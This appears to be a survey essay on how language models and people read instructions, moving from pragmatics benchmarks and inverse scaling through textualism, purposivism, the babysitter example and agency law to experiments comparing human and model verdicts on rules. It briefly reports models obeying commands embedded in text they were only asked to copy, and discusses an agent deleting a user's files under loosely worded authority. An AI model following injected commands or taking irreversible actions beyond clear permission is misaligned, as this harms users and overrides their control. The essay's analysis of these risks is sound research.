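Models do worse on longer dialogue. Cao and colleagues took scenes from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and replaced the characters' names. Gemini recognised the irony 95% of the time but picked the right punchline only 78%, compared with 100% for jokes in the written set. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 63% to 27% on punchlines and from 65% to 48% on irony. When models chose wrongly in these scenes, they were more likely than people to choose the literal reading.

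Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure a model is. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) adapted a party game in which a player guesses a hidden number from a clue. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person gave the clue "early winter" for the number 70, and 40 other people guessed 76 on average. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, larger models guessed closer to the target, and the largest were nearly as accurate as people.

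But the models concentrated their guesses on a few numbers, while people's guesses were spread out. This may be the kind of overconfidence that the Rational Speech Act model produces when a listener assumes the speaker chose their words more carefully than they did. The evidence is not conclusive, because the human spread comes from disagreement among 40 people, each of whom may have been quite sure. The models were weaker at giving clues. People guessing from Qwen3-32B's clues missed the target by 15.5 points on average, compared with 9.0 for human clues. Having the model choose among 32 possible clues by simulating a listener cut the error to 11.9.

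### Longer reasoning and the word "some"

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only reasoning effort. They gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys do. In 30 of 40 open models, longer reasoning made the literal reading of "some" or "or" more common. In Qwen3-32B, the share of "not all" readings fell by 51 percentage points. GPT-5 shifted 21 points in the same direction. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted in the opposite direction, although Claude's shift reversed when the question offered three options instead of yes and no.

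Kou and colleagues also tracked when the interpretation changed by cutting the reasoning short at various points and asking for an answer. In Qwen3-8B, 128 tokens of reasoning raised the share of "not all" interpretations by 37 points, but after about 1,000 tokens the share was 22 points below its starting level. The model tended to reach the everyday interpretation first and then shift away from it with further reasoning. People are more literal when they have very little time, so brief reasoning affects the model much as extra time affects people, while long reasoning has the opposite effect.

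Both readings are legitimate, so this is not a loss of competence. Even so, an agent told to send a client "the summary or the full report" might, after long reasoning, treat sending both as acceptable. The effect is confined to a few logical words. Longer reasoning mostly helped where the meaning depends on the situation. In the same Qwen3-8B, reasoning improved accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language.

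### When expectations override the words

Larger models know more about what people usually write, which can interfere with following an instruction to write something unusual. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find tasks on which models get worse as scale increases. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They mainly compared models trained with different amounts of computation.

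In one winning task, *Resisting Correction*, the model has to repeat its input. The prompt shows some sentences copied word for word, followed by one with a mistake, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." Small models usually copied "prios", while larger ones more often wrote "priors". The trend was steeper in some instruction-tuned models. In *Memo Trap*, the model has to write a quote that ends in "heavy", and the prompt supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. People who checked a sample of each task always agreed with the intended answer.

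This failure is the opposite of brittle literalism, because the person means the request literally and the model departs from it. The change also reflects little inference about intent, since nothing in the prompt suggests the person wants the spelling fixed. A paralegal who asks for an exact copy of a misspelled witness statement needs the misspellings kept.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute both results to a strong prior, meaning an expectation from pretraining that outweighs the information in the prompt. Bayes' rule shows how a model could get better at following instructions and still fail more often:

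odds of copying "prios" = (odds of "prios" before the instruction) × (how strongly the instruction favours "prios")

An example with invented numbers illustrates how performance at copying a misspelled word could fall and then recover as models grow. Before the instruction is taken into account, a small model's odds are 10 to 1 for the correct spelling. The instruction to copy shifts the odds towards the misspelling by a factor of 40, so the model is 4 times as likely to copy the word as to correct it. In a larger model, the instruction shifts the odds by a factor of 200, but the initial odds for the correct spelling are 1,000 to 1, so the model is 5 times as likely to correct the word. In a still larger model, the instruction's factor rises to 20,000 while the initial odds only double to 2,000 to 1, so the model is 10 times as likely to copy the word.

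Wei, Kim and colleagues found such a recovery when they ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, still only fell on four, and improved throughout on one. The table gives accuracy on the two tasks above and on *Redefine*, in which the prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. Chance accuracy is 50%.

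| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction, one extra example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap, one example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

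The recovery was only partial. Without an example, the largest PaLM was still less accurate than the smallest on all three tasks, and below chance on two of them. One worked example helped a lot, which suggests that the larger models could do the task but had not given the instruction enough weight. Wei and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they did not test, that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as reciting a famous quote. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it.

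A rising trend can also reverse. In *Prompt Injection*, another winning task, the model has to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them. Models first improved with scale as they learned to copy, then got worse as they began to follow the commands.

The contest's results include no model newer than GPT-4, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than of how current models behave. Later papers still report inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in model families of up to 405 billion parameters. These problems make up 4% to 11% of each benchmark. Some of them would turn up by chance in any large set of questions,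 and they test knowledge and reasoning rather than obedience to unusual instructions.

### Adapting to a particular speaker

People adjust their inferences to the speaker, as in Grodner and Sedivy's experiment with the tall cup. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this too. It compares models from three developers, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

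The model builds structures from coloured blocks on a grid, following 20 instructions from each of two speakers. Eight of each speaker's instructions are complete, and the other 12 leave out either the colour or the number of blocks, as in "stack three blocks". The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. This inference is always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but right in only 4 of the 12 cases for the other, Literal Lisa, although the details Lisa does give are always correct. After each attempt the model learns what the speaker wanted, so it can work out that Lisa's omissions are uninformative.

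In the first experiment, the three models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. Without any training for the task, GPT drew the natural inference with Pia in 98% of cases, Claude in 92% and Gemini in 89%. With Lisa, GPT dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92%. On incomplete instructions, GPT's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's only 0.1 lower. On complete instructions the speaker made no difference, so the models were not treating Lisa as unreliable about everything. People who did the same task showed a larger gap in confidence than any of the models.

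The second experiment, *Build What I Mean*, replaced the ratings with a chance to ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. By giving up 5 points, the model could ask one question per round and get a correct answer. The last column follows from the other figures and the scoring rule.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points over 40 rounds |
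|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | about 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | about 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | about 225 |

GPT's confidence ratings had adapted best, yet it never asked Lisa a question. Gemini asked about almost every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it, and lost so many points by asking that it scored lower than GPT despite building more structures correctly. Claude asked slightly more often with Lisa. A builder who never asked, always made the natural inference and made no other mistakes would score 240, more than any of the three models. One who asked about every incomplete instruction would score 280, and one who asked only Lisa would score 340, although no builder could quite reach 340 without knowing from the start which speaker to trust.

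People did distinguish between the speakers. The 40 participants who asked any questions, about half the sample, asked them in 37% of rounds with Lisa and 28% with Pia. The comparison is rough because these participants did the confidence version, where they lost no points for asking questions and got no answers.

The three models may also be more sensitive to speakers than most models, because Bila and colleagues left out Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 after a pilot in which both reported full confidence whatever the instruction. Even the three models they kept gave a wrong explanation when asked to compare the speakers at the end of the confidence experiment. Their answers correctly described Pia as easier to follow, but attributed this to Lisa leaving out more details, when both speakers had left out the same number.

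## Text and purpose in the interpretation of statutes

Lawyers have argued for centuries about when someone who must carry out another person's written command may depart from its words. In one of their best-known examples, from *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the German-born jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber listed eight things she means but doesn't say. The servant should go soon or at the usual hour, and use the money to pay for the meat, not keep it as a present. He should buy the cut the household normally uses for soup, get the best he can at a fair price, and go to the family's butcher or a convenient stall. He should return the change, add nothing harmful to the meat on the way home, and remember that it is for the family, not for him.

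Lieber adds that the housekeeper could still have been misunderstood after stating all eight points, because each would need further explanation, without end. Judges still quote the passage. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, cites a 2013 opinion by Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, as an example.

According to Klass (2015), in *Interpretation and Construction 1*, scholars commonly trace the distinction between interpretation and construction to Lieber's book. For Lieber, interpretation finds the meaning the author intended, while construction draws conclusions that the words don't express but that fit their spirit. A servant who buys shin of beef because the family always has it is interpreting. If he finds no beef and brings home a chicken so that the family can still have soup, he is using construction, and he can be less sure that the housekeeper will approve.

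Disputes about interpreting statutes are largely about how much judges should look beyond a law's words to its purpose. *Purposivism* is the view that judges should read a statute in light of the purpose the legislature enacted it to achieve. *Textualism* is the view that they should apply it according to what its words would convey to a reasonable reader.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car might not be. The judge applies the rule to cases in the core, but has to decide those in the penumbra partly by considering what the rule ought to achieve.

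Fuller replied that readers need the purpose even in core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as plainly a vehicle as a car is, yet few people would be sure that the rule against vehicles forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright on a bench at three in the morning. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but is still awake when the police arrive. Taken literally, the rule applies to the passenger but not to the man with the blanket, even though it was presumably meant to stop people from doing what he did.

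The cases of the two men in the station don't support Fuller equally well. Sparing the passenger makes an exception to the rule's words and hurts nobody who relied on them, but fining the man with the blanket punishes someone who, on any ordinary reading, had not yet broken the rule.

The US Supreme Court made a similar exception much earlier, in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). An 1885 law banned helping to bring a foreigner into the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church hired an English clergyman as its rector, and the government sued for the penalty. The Court accepted that the contract fell within the letter of the law but ruled for the church, reasoning that it fell outside the law's spirit and its makers' intention.

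The evidence for this was fairly strong. Congress had been responding to employers who shipped in cheap unskilled workers, and a Senate committee had reported that it would have preferred the words "manual labor" but did not want to delay the bill. However, the law also listed exceptions for actors, singers, lecturers and others, but not clergymen. If the law covered only manual work, Congress had no need to exempt lecturers. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule later pointed out that the bill did not pass in that session. The Senate amended it in the next session and kept the broad words. The Court had relied on a real statement of purpose, but it was only part of the record.

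### The case for purpose

Henry Hart (no relation to H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks gave purposivism its standard form in *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials from 1958. They held that a court should work out what purpose to attribute to a statute, presuming that the legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable aims. The court should then read the words to carry out that purpose as well as it can, without giving them a meaning they will not bear.

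The best argument for interpreting statutes by their purpose is that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case. In The New Republic's *Scalia's Legal Reasoning is Incoherent*, Posner argued that a judge thwarts the legislature by refusing to apply a statute to an unforeseen situation that falls within its aim but fits its wording badly. Textualists, by contrast, regard such a refusal as deference to the legislature.

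He had made the point in the 1980s with a military example. A lieutenant leading the front platoon in an attack meets an unexpected enemy pillbox. He can attack it head-on or go round it to the left, so he radios his company commander for orders. The reply begins "Go", but then the signal breaks up and the lieutenant can't restore contact. He would be making a serious mistake if he did nothing because he had received no intelligible order. He doesn't know which route his commander chose, but he knows his commander wanted him to get past the pillbox.

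Posner thought the lieutenant must work within the army's doctrine and imagine what his commander would want, given what both of them know, rather than do what he likes best. Posner also did not share Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable. Interest groups push through many statutes for selfish ends, and a judge who assumes that every statute aims at a sensible result will tend to read his own idea of sense into it.

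The example is persuasive partly because standing still is plainly the worst choice. When a court finds that a statute does not apply, however, it often leaves people's existing arrangements in place, which may be tolerable until the legislature acts.

### The case for the text

The leading textualists, Justice Antonin Scalia, Judge Frank Easterbrook and the Harvard scholar John Manning, have argued that a statute is a bargain, and that its limits are as much a part of the bargain as its aim. Suppose that legislators who want cleaner rivers can pass a law only by confining it to factories, because members from farming districts would otherwise vote against it. A judge who extends the law to farms because they also pollute rivers serves its purpose but overrides the compromise that allowed it to pass. Easterbrook went further and proposed in 1983 that courts treat a statute as inapplicable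 unless it expressly addresses the matter or leaves it to judges to develop the law. Posner objected that much legislation would then be obsolete within a few years.

Textualists also value predictability. People who must obey a statute can read it, or pay a lawyer to, but they can't be expected to reconstruct what a legislative committee intended.

Textualists also want to restrain the interpreter. A judge can describe the purpose of the law in *Holy Trinity* as keeping out cheap manual labour, protecting American workers, or promoting national prosperity. These descriptions lead to different results, so the judge can pick the one that gives the result he already wanted. Scalia therefore looked for what he called "objectified" intent, the intent a reasonable person would gather from the text read alongside the rest of the law.

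Textualists are still not literalists. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had tried to trade a machine gun for cocaine, and the law added 30 years to the sentence of anyone who "uses" such a weapon in a drug crime. The majority held that bartering with a gun is using it. Scalia dissented, writing that someone who asks whether you use a cane isn't asking whether you have your grandfather's walking stick on display in the hall. His reasoning resembles Grice's account of how listeners infer what a speaker means. According to Manning, both schools read words in context, but textualists give priority to evidence of how people use words, while purposivists give priority to evidence of the policy the legislature was pursuing.

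### Absurd results

Courts have long been willing to depart from a statute's clear words when following them would be absurd. In *United States v. Kirby* (1869), prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to him. It cited an old law of Bologna that punished "whoever drew blood in the streets". The Court noted that jurists agreed this law did not cover a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in the street.

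Manning argued in 2003 that the absurdity doctrine should worry textualists. A result that strikes a judge as absurd may be the awkward result of a compromise, and nothing clearly separates the absurd from the merely unwise. A judge who is allowed to correct absurd results can easily start correcting unwise ones. Manning argued that many of the famous cases need no special doctrine. In a criminal code, a reasonable reader takes "drew blood" to describe violence, so the law never covered the surgeon.

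That answer doesn't cover every case. A rule of evidence, since amended by Congress, told judges to weigh unfair prejudice to "the defendant" before letting lawyers bring up a witness's criminal record. Read literally, it protected the party being sued in a civil case but not the party suing. In *Green v. Bock Laundry* (1989), even Scalia agreed that the rule could not mean this. He read "defendant" as "criminal defendant" because that reading departed least from the words.

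### The babysitter

Context can also take away permission that the words seem to give. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency. The Court held that the law did not allow it. It added that government agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, a principle called the *major questions doctrine*. Justice Elena Kagan had earlier accused textualists of using the doctrine to avoid following the text when they disliked the result. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, a textualist, wrote separately to argue that the doctrine follows from how people ordinarily understand instructions.

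In Barrett's example, a parent going away for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The trip fits the parent's words, and it may well have served the parent's purpose better than an afternoon at the cinema. Barrett still thinks it highly doubtful that a reasonable babysitter would have thought the instruction allowed it.

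Other facts could change her view. The parent might have left tickets to the park on the counter, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandmother. The permission can therefore be wider or narrower than the words alone suggest, and it can depend on facts that the parent never communicated.

Her reasoning resembles Grice's maxim of quantity. A parent who wanted to permit something so unusual would normally say more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten parents who wanted the trip would say only "make sure the kids have fun", compared with eight in ten who wanted an ordinary weekend. The phrase alone would then multiply the odds in favour of an ordinary weekend by eight. The tickets on the counter would shift the odds back towards the trip. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative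 law, the argument depends on the empirical claim that people don't give their agents high-stakes powers without speaking clearly. Researchers have since tested such examples in surveys.

Barrett looks for comparable signs when an agency claims a power from Congress. She is suspicious if the agency relies on a minor provision for a sweeping measure, acts outside its usual field, or discovers the power in a statute that has been in force for decades. Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had misread a deliberately generous instruction. In her view, Congress could not predict the next emergency, so it gave the Secretary wide discretion, and he used it. Her objection points to a drawback of Barrett's approach, which is that an agent that always expects more detail will do too little when its principal really does want to give it broad discretion.

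### The tariff case

The Supreme Court (2026) returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under a 1977 law that allows the president, in a declared emergency, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Six of the nine justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the doctrine.

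The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) sorts the justices into three camps. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Barrett and Neil Gorsuch, applied the doctrine. The government had boasted that the tariffs would reduce deficits by $4 trillion, and Roberts treated that scale as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted the power in such vague words. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. They reasoned that "regulate" doesn't normally include taxing and that Congress uses words such as "duty" when it means tariffs. The three dissenters, led by Brett Kavanaugh, accepted the doctrine but thought that the law was clear enough to satisfy it and that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs anyway. Six justices therefore still support the doctrine, but they disagree about what it requires.

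Gorsuch and Barrett argued about the babysitter example in the case. Gorsuch denied that common sense about language explains it, since children do have fun on rollercoasters. He relied instead on a norm about delegated power, under which an agent needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. He argued that nobody would object to the trip if one parent left the children with the other and said the same words. He found the norm in old cases on private agents, such as an 1841 English decision that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owners' credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. Gorsuch argued that courts read such powers strictly to protect principals from agents who exploit loose wording.

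Barrett replied that she had never relied on common sense alone, because legal conventions and the relationship between the parties are also part of the context in which a reasonable person reads an instruction. She suggested that she and Gorsuch might differ only about how clear the permission has to be.

That difference could matter to an AI agent. Suppose the finance manager tells her agent to do whatever it takes to get the shared drive ready for the auditors, and that morning she has turned on its ability to delete files. Barrett could treat her turning it on as a clue that the instruction covers deletion, like the tickets on the counter. On Gorsuch's approach, if deleting the files counts as extraordinary, the manager would have to mention deletion, even if the best guess is that she would be happy with it.

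### Does expertise entitle an agent to fill gaps?

For forty years, under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute the agency administered. One justification was that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the agency's experts by leaving the statute ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, and the statute did not say whether it could. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and that ambiguity alone does not mean Congress delegated the decision to the agency.

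Expertise still matters after the ruling. An agency's knowledge can still persuade a court, and Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Kagan, dissenting again, pointed to gaps in statutes that seem to call for specialists, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". She thought Congress would generally prefer scientists to answer that question. So even in her view, expertise matters because it is evidence of whom the principal would want to decide.

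An agent's lack of expertise can also count against it more than expertise counts in its favour. Barrett treats an agency's acting outside its field as a sign that it has exceeded its authority. In the tariff case, Gorsuch agreed that if tariffs are within any executive official's expertise, they are within the president's, but he still ruled against the president.

*Loper Bright* is only a limited guide to private instructions because it relies on a statute that tells courts to decide questions of law. No such statute governs a housekeeper and her servant. When she doesn't specify the cut of meat, she does delegate the choice to him, because he knows what the family eats.

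### The law of agency

A closer legal model for a user and an AI agent is the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as estate agents and company employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises that law for the United States. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the words and conduct of the principal (the person the agent acts for) state or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning prevails. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, including the two parties' past dealings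 and the customs of the trade.

Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, illustrates the limits of interpreting by purpose with a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket. But the request doesn't authorise him to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology, even though better brakes are in some sense what the customer wants.

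An agent's incidental acts can have consequences that the principal never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered shingles and opened the packages. The court held that the contract terms printed on the packages bound the homeowners.

DeMott (2015), the *Restatement*'s chief drafter, stresses in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent is an extension of the principal, not a substitute. Whereas a trustee must act in the beneficiary's best interests, an agent must interpret its instructions faithfully, according to what it reasonably believes the principal would want when it acts, and the principal can give new instructions. In her view, an agent that overrides its instructions has misunderstood its job, even if it correctly judged what would be good for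 the principal.

### Where the comparison with legislatures breaks down

Several of the arguments about interpreting statutes depend on differences between a legislature and the user of a language model. The user is usually one person, who can answer a question and correct a misreading. A legislature has hundreds of members, many of whom may have left office before a case reaches court, and its statutes bind strangers who need fair warning of what is forbidden.

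The argument from bargains mostly fails for a single user. The finance manager's instruction is not a compromise with anyone else, so an agent can read it in light of her purpose without breaking a deal. The agent also has no reason to ignore her earlier emails the way a textualist ignores committee reports. The argument is stronger when several people wrote the instruction. The company's rule about documents under legal hold may be a compromise between its lawyers and the finance team, and an agent that made an exception for the manager would upset that compromise. The rules that a developer writes for millions of users are even more like a statute, because people who had no part in writing them rely on them.

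Fair notice matters more when an agent can access other people's files, because those people never saw the instruction it was given. Even when an instruction affects only the person who gave it, she still needs to be able to predict what the agent will do.

Posner's lieutenant is justified in guessing because his radio is dead and waiting would ruin the attack. Most users can be reached and most office tasks can wait a few minutes, so the example does little to justify an agent that guesses about something important when it could have asked a short question. Lieber's point still holds, because even a user who answers every question has to leave most of her meaning unsaid.

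The textualists' case for restraint also applies to AI agents, and it may be stronger for them than for judges. A judge hears lawyers for both sides and publishes reasons, and the decision can usually be appealed. An agent often acts before anyone has argued against its reading, and it can describe a user's purpose just as broadly as a judge can describe a legislature's. An instruction that looks absurd calls for the same caution. It is unlikely to reflect a political compromise, as an odd statute might, but the user may know something that makes it sensible.

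The babysitter example needs the least adjustment because she already works for a private person. Gorsuch gives a reason to be stricter with presidents than with private agents. A parent can withdraw a babysitter's authority, but Congress can rarely recover a power once a court has found that the president holds it, because the president can veto the attempt. But withdrawing authority only prevents future mistakes. Cutting off the agent's access to the drive doesn't restore the manager's files if the agent has permanently deleted them. The case for requiring clear permission before an irreversible action is therefore nearly as strong in an office as in government.

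## Experiments on letter and purpose, with people and with models

Hart and Fuller relied on their own judgment about what the park rule forbade, as Barrett did about what a babysitter would think. Researchers have since presented such cases to thousands of people, and more recently to language models, to measure how much a rule's words and its purpose affect their answers.

### The standard design

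A typical experiment states a rule and the reason for it, describes what somebody did, and asks whether that person broke the rule. Researchers vary separately whether the conduct violates the text and whether it defeats the purpose. One example comes from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, a paper they expanded in August 2026. A rule bans shoes in an apartment in order to keep the floor clean, and a visitor arrives in one of four states:

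| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Violates the text** | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| **Complies with the text** | Bare, very dirty feet | Bare, clean feet |

Text and purpose lead to the same answer about the boots and the clean feet. But a strict textualist would say that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule and the one with dirty feet did not, and a strict purposivist would say the reverse. In Fuller's railway station example, the passenger who nods off resembles the visitor in new shoes, and the man with the blanket resembles the one with dirty feet.

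Because the story states the purpose, these experiments measure how much weight people give it. They do not test whether people can infer an unstated purpose, which following a user's instruction usually requires.

### What people do

Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that a rule's text and purpose both affected people's verdicts, the text more so. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found the same general preference for the text across 15 field sites in different cultures. The strength of this preference varied a great deal because people's moral opinions of the act influenced their verdicts more in some places than in others. Legal experts set their moral opinions aside more than laypeople did.

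Hannikainen and colleagues also tested why people might favour the text. They had pairs of participants play a game in which both players gained by reaching the same verdict without communicating. This made people follow the rule's literal meaning more closely. The researchers argue that people who disagree about the morality behind a rule can still expect each other to read the same words, which makes the literal meaning an obvious one to agree on.

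The game supports the textualists' argument from predictability, at least for strangers. It is not evidence that the literal reading is closer to what the rule's author meant. A finance manager and her agent only need to agree with each other, and her earlier messages may help them do that better than the ordinary meaning of "old" would.

Time pressure also affects how much people rely on a rule's text and its purpose. In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, which Nunes and colleagues reanalysed, some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds first. Violating the text raised the share who said the rule was broken by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the group that waited. Defeating the purpose raised it by about 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the other. So hurried people relied less on the text, whereas in Bott and Noveck's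 experiment hurried people were more likely to take "some" literally. A likely reason is that a story about misconduct, unlike a sentence about elephants, provokes an immediate moral reaction, which a short wait allows people to suppress.

### The babysitter survey

*Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) tested Barrett's babysitter example on 475 Americans. Each read one of five accounts of how the babysitter responded to the instruction to make sure the kids had fun. After critics objected that only parents' opinions should count, the researchers repeated the survey with 445 people and asked whether they had children.

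| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction (first survey) | Said it violated the instruction (second survey) | Average reasonableness, 1 to 7 (first survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a movie | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Played cards with them and never used the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.8 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.7 |
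| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.1 |
| Rented a movie and watched it alone | 89% | 81% | 3.3 |

Only 8% thought the amusement park trip violated the instruction. The figure was 7% among parents in the second survey and 10% among people who had hired a babysitter. Tobia and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers do not share Barrett's intuition.

However, Barrett asked whether a reasonable babysitter would have thought the trip was allowed, and two questions in the second survey were closer to that. 85% of people said the instruction authorised the trip, but only 57% said an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. Tobia and colleagues suspect that asking about an imagined reader measures something other than people's own view of what the words mean. Even so, roughly four in ten people sided with Barrett on that question, far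 more than the earlier 8%. Every version of the story ended with the children having fun, and no participant had to pay the bill, so participants may have been more lenient than a real parent would be.

People also distinguished following an instruction from responding to it sensibly. They rated hiring the alligator below the middle of the reasonableness scale, but few thought it violated the instruction. Their judgments of whether an instruction was violated followed their views of its literal meaning more closely than their views of its purpose, while their ratings of reasonableness followed the purpose. A user could therefore accept that an agent followed her instruction and still be angry about the result.

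Tobia and colleagues also tested the claim, often used to defend the major questions doctrine, that words become less clear when more depends on them. In one story, Bob and his wife are deciding whether to wait until Saturday to deposit some money, and Bob says he knows the bank will be open. When little depended on the timing, 95% of participants agreed that he knew. When a delay would have left the couple in serious trouble, 86% did. But the stakes made no detectable difference to whether participants found the bank's published opening hours clear. If this holds for instructions, a clear permission to delete files doesn't become vaguer because the files are valuable. An agent still has good reason to check, since a misreading would do more harm.

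### Models given the same cases

Almeida and colleagues ran several of these experiments on language models in 2024 and found that the models' verdicts correlated very highly with people's. But the original stories were already on the internet, so the models might have seen both the stories and the answers in training. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new stories to match the old ones. In one old story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, and a blind customer enters with a guide dog. In the new version, a disabled customer brings a service dog. The researchers gave both sets to 115 people and to four models whose training data predated the new stories: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and a Llama model with 90 billion parameters.

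Both text and purpose strongly affected every model's verdicts on both the old and the new stories. The researchers had not expected people to give slightly less weight to the text in the new stories than in the old ones, but they did, and so did all four models. Memorised answers cannot easily explain this agreement, because no answers to the new stories had been published.

Models agree with people on average but differ widely from one another. In a related experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken in about 89% to 98% of cases that violated only its text and 18% to 24% of cases that violated only its purpose. For Gemini Pro, the ranges were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%. Claude was close to strict textualism, while Gemini gave text and purpose similar weight. Each range covers two versions of the prompt, one with a reminder that only 4 seconds were available and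 one with an instruction to reflect for 15 seconds. Neither version could change how long the models computed, but both Claude and Gemini became more textualist about new-shoes cases when told to reflect. GPT-4o and Llama did not respond to the difference in prompts.

Nunes and colleagues also varied the actual reasoning effort of five models available in mid-2026. More effort made no clear difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the text fell from about 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B also moved somewhat towards purpose. With 60 runs per model at each setting, the experiment could have missed small shifts. Still, it showed no sign that more reasoning makes models more literal about rules, whereas Kou and colleagues found that longer reasoning usually made the literal reading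 of "some" more common.

### Models as judges

Legal scholars call a judge *formalist* for applying the law regardless of sympathy or a sense of fairness. Eric Posner, a son of the judge quoted earlier, has tested whether models fit this description. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and which side the precedent favoured. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, and none worked.

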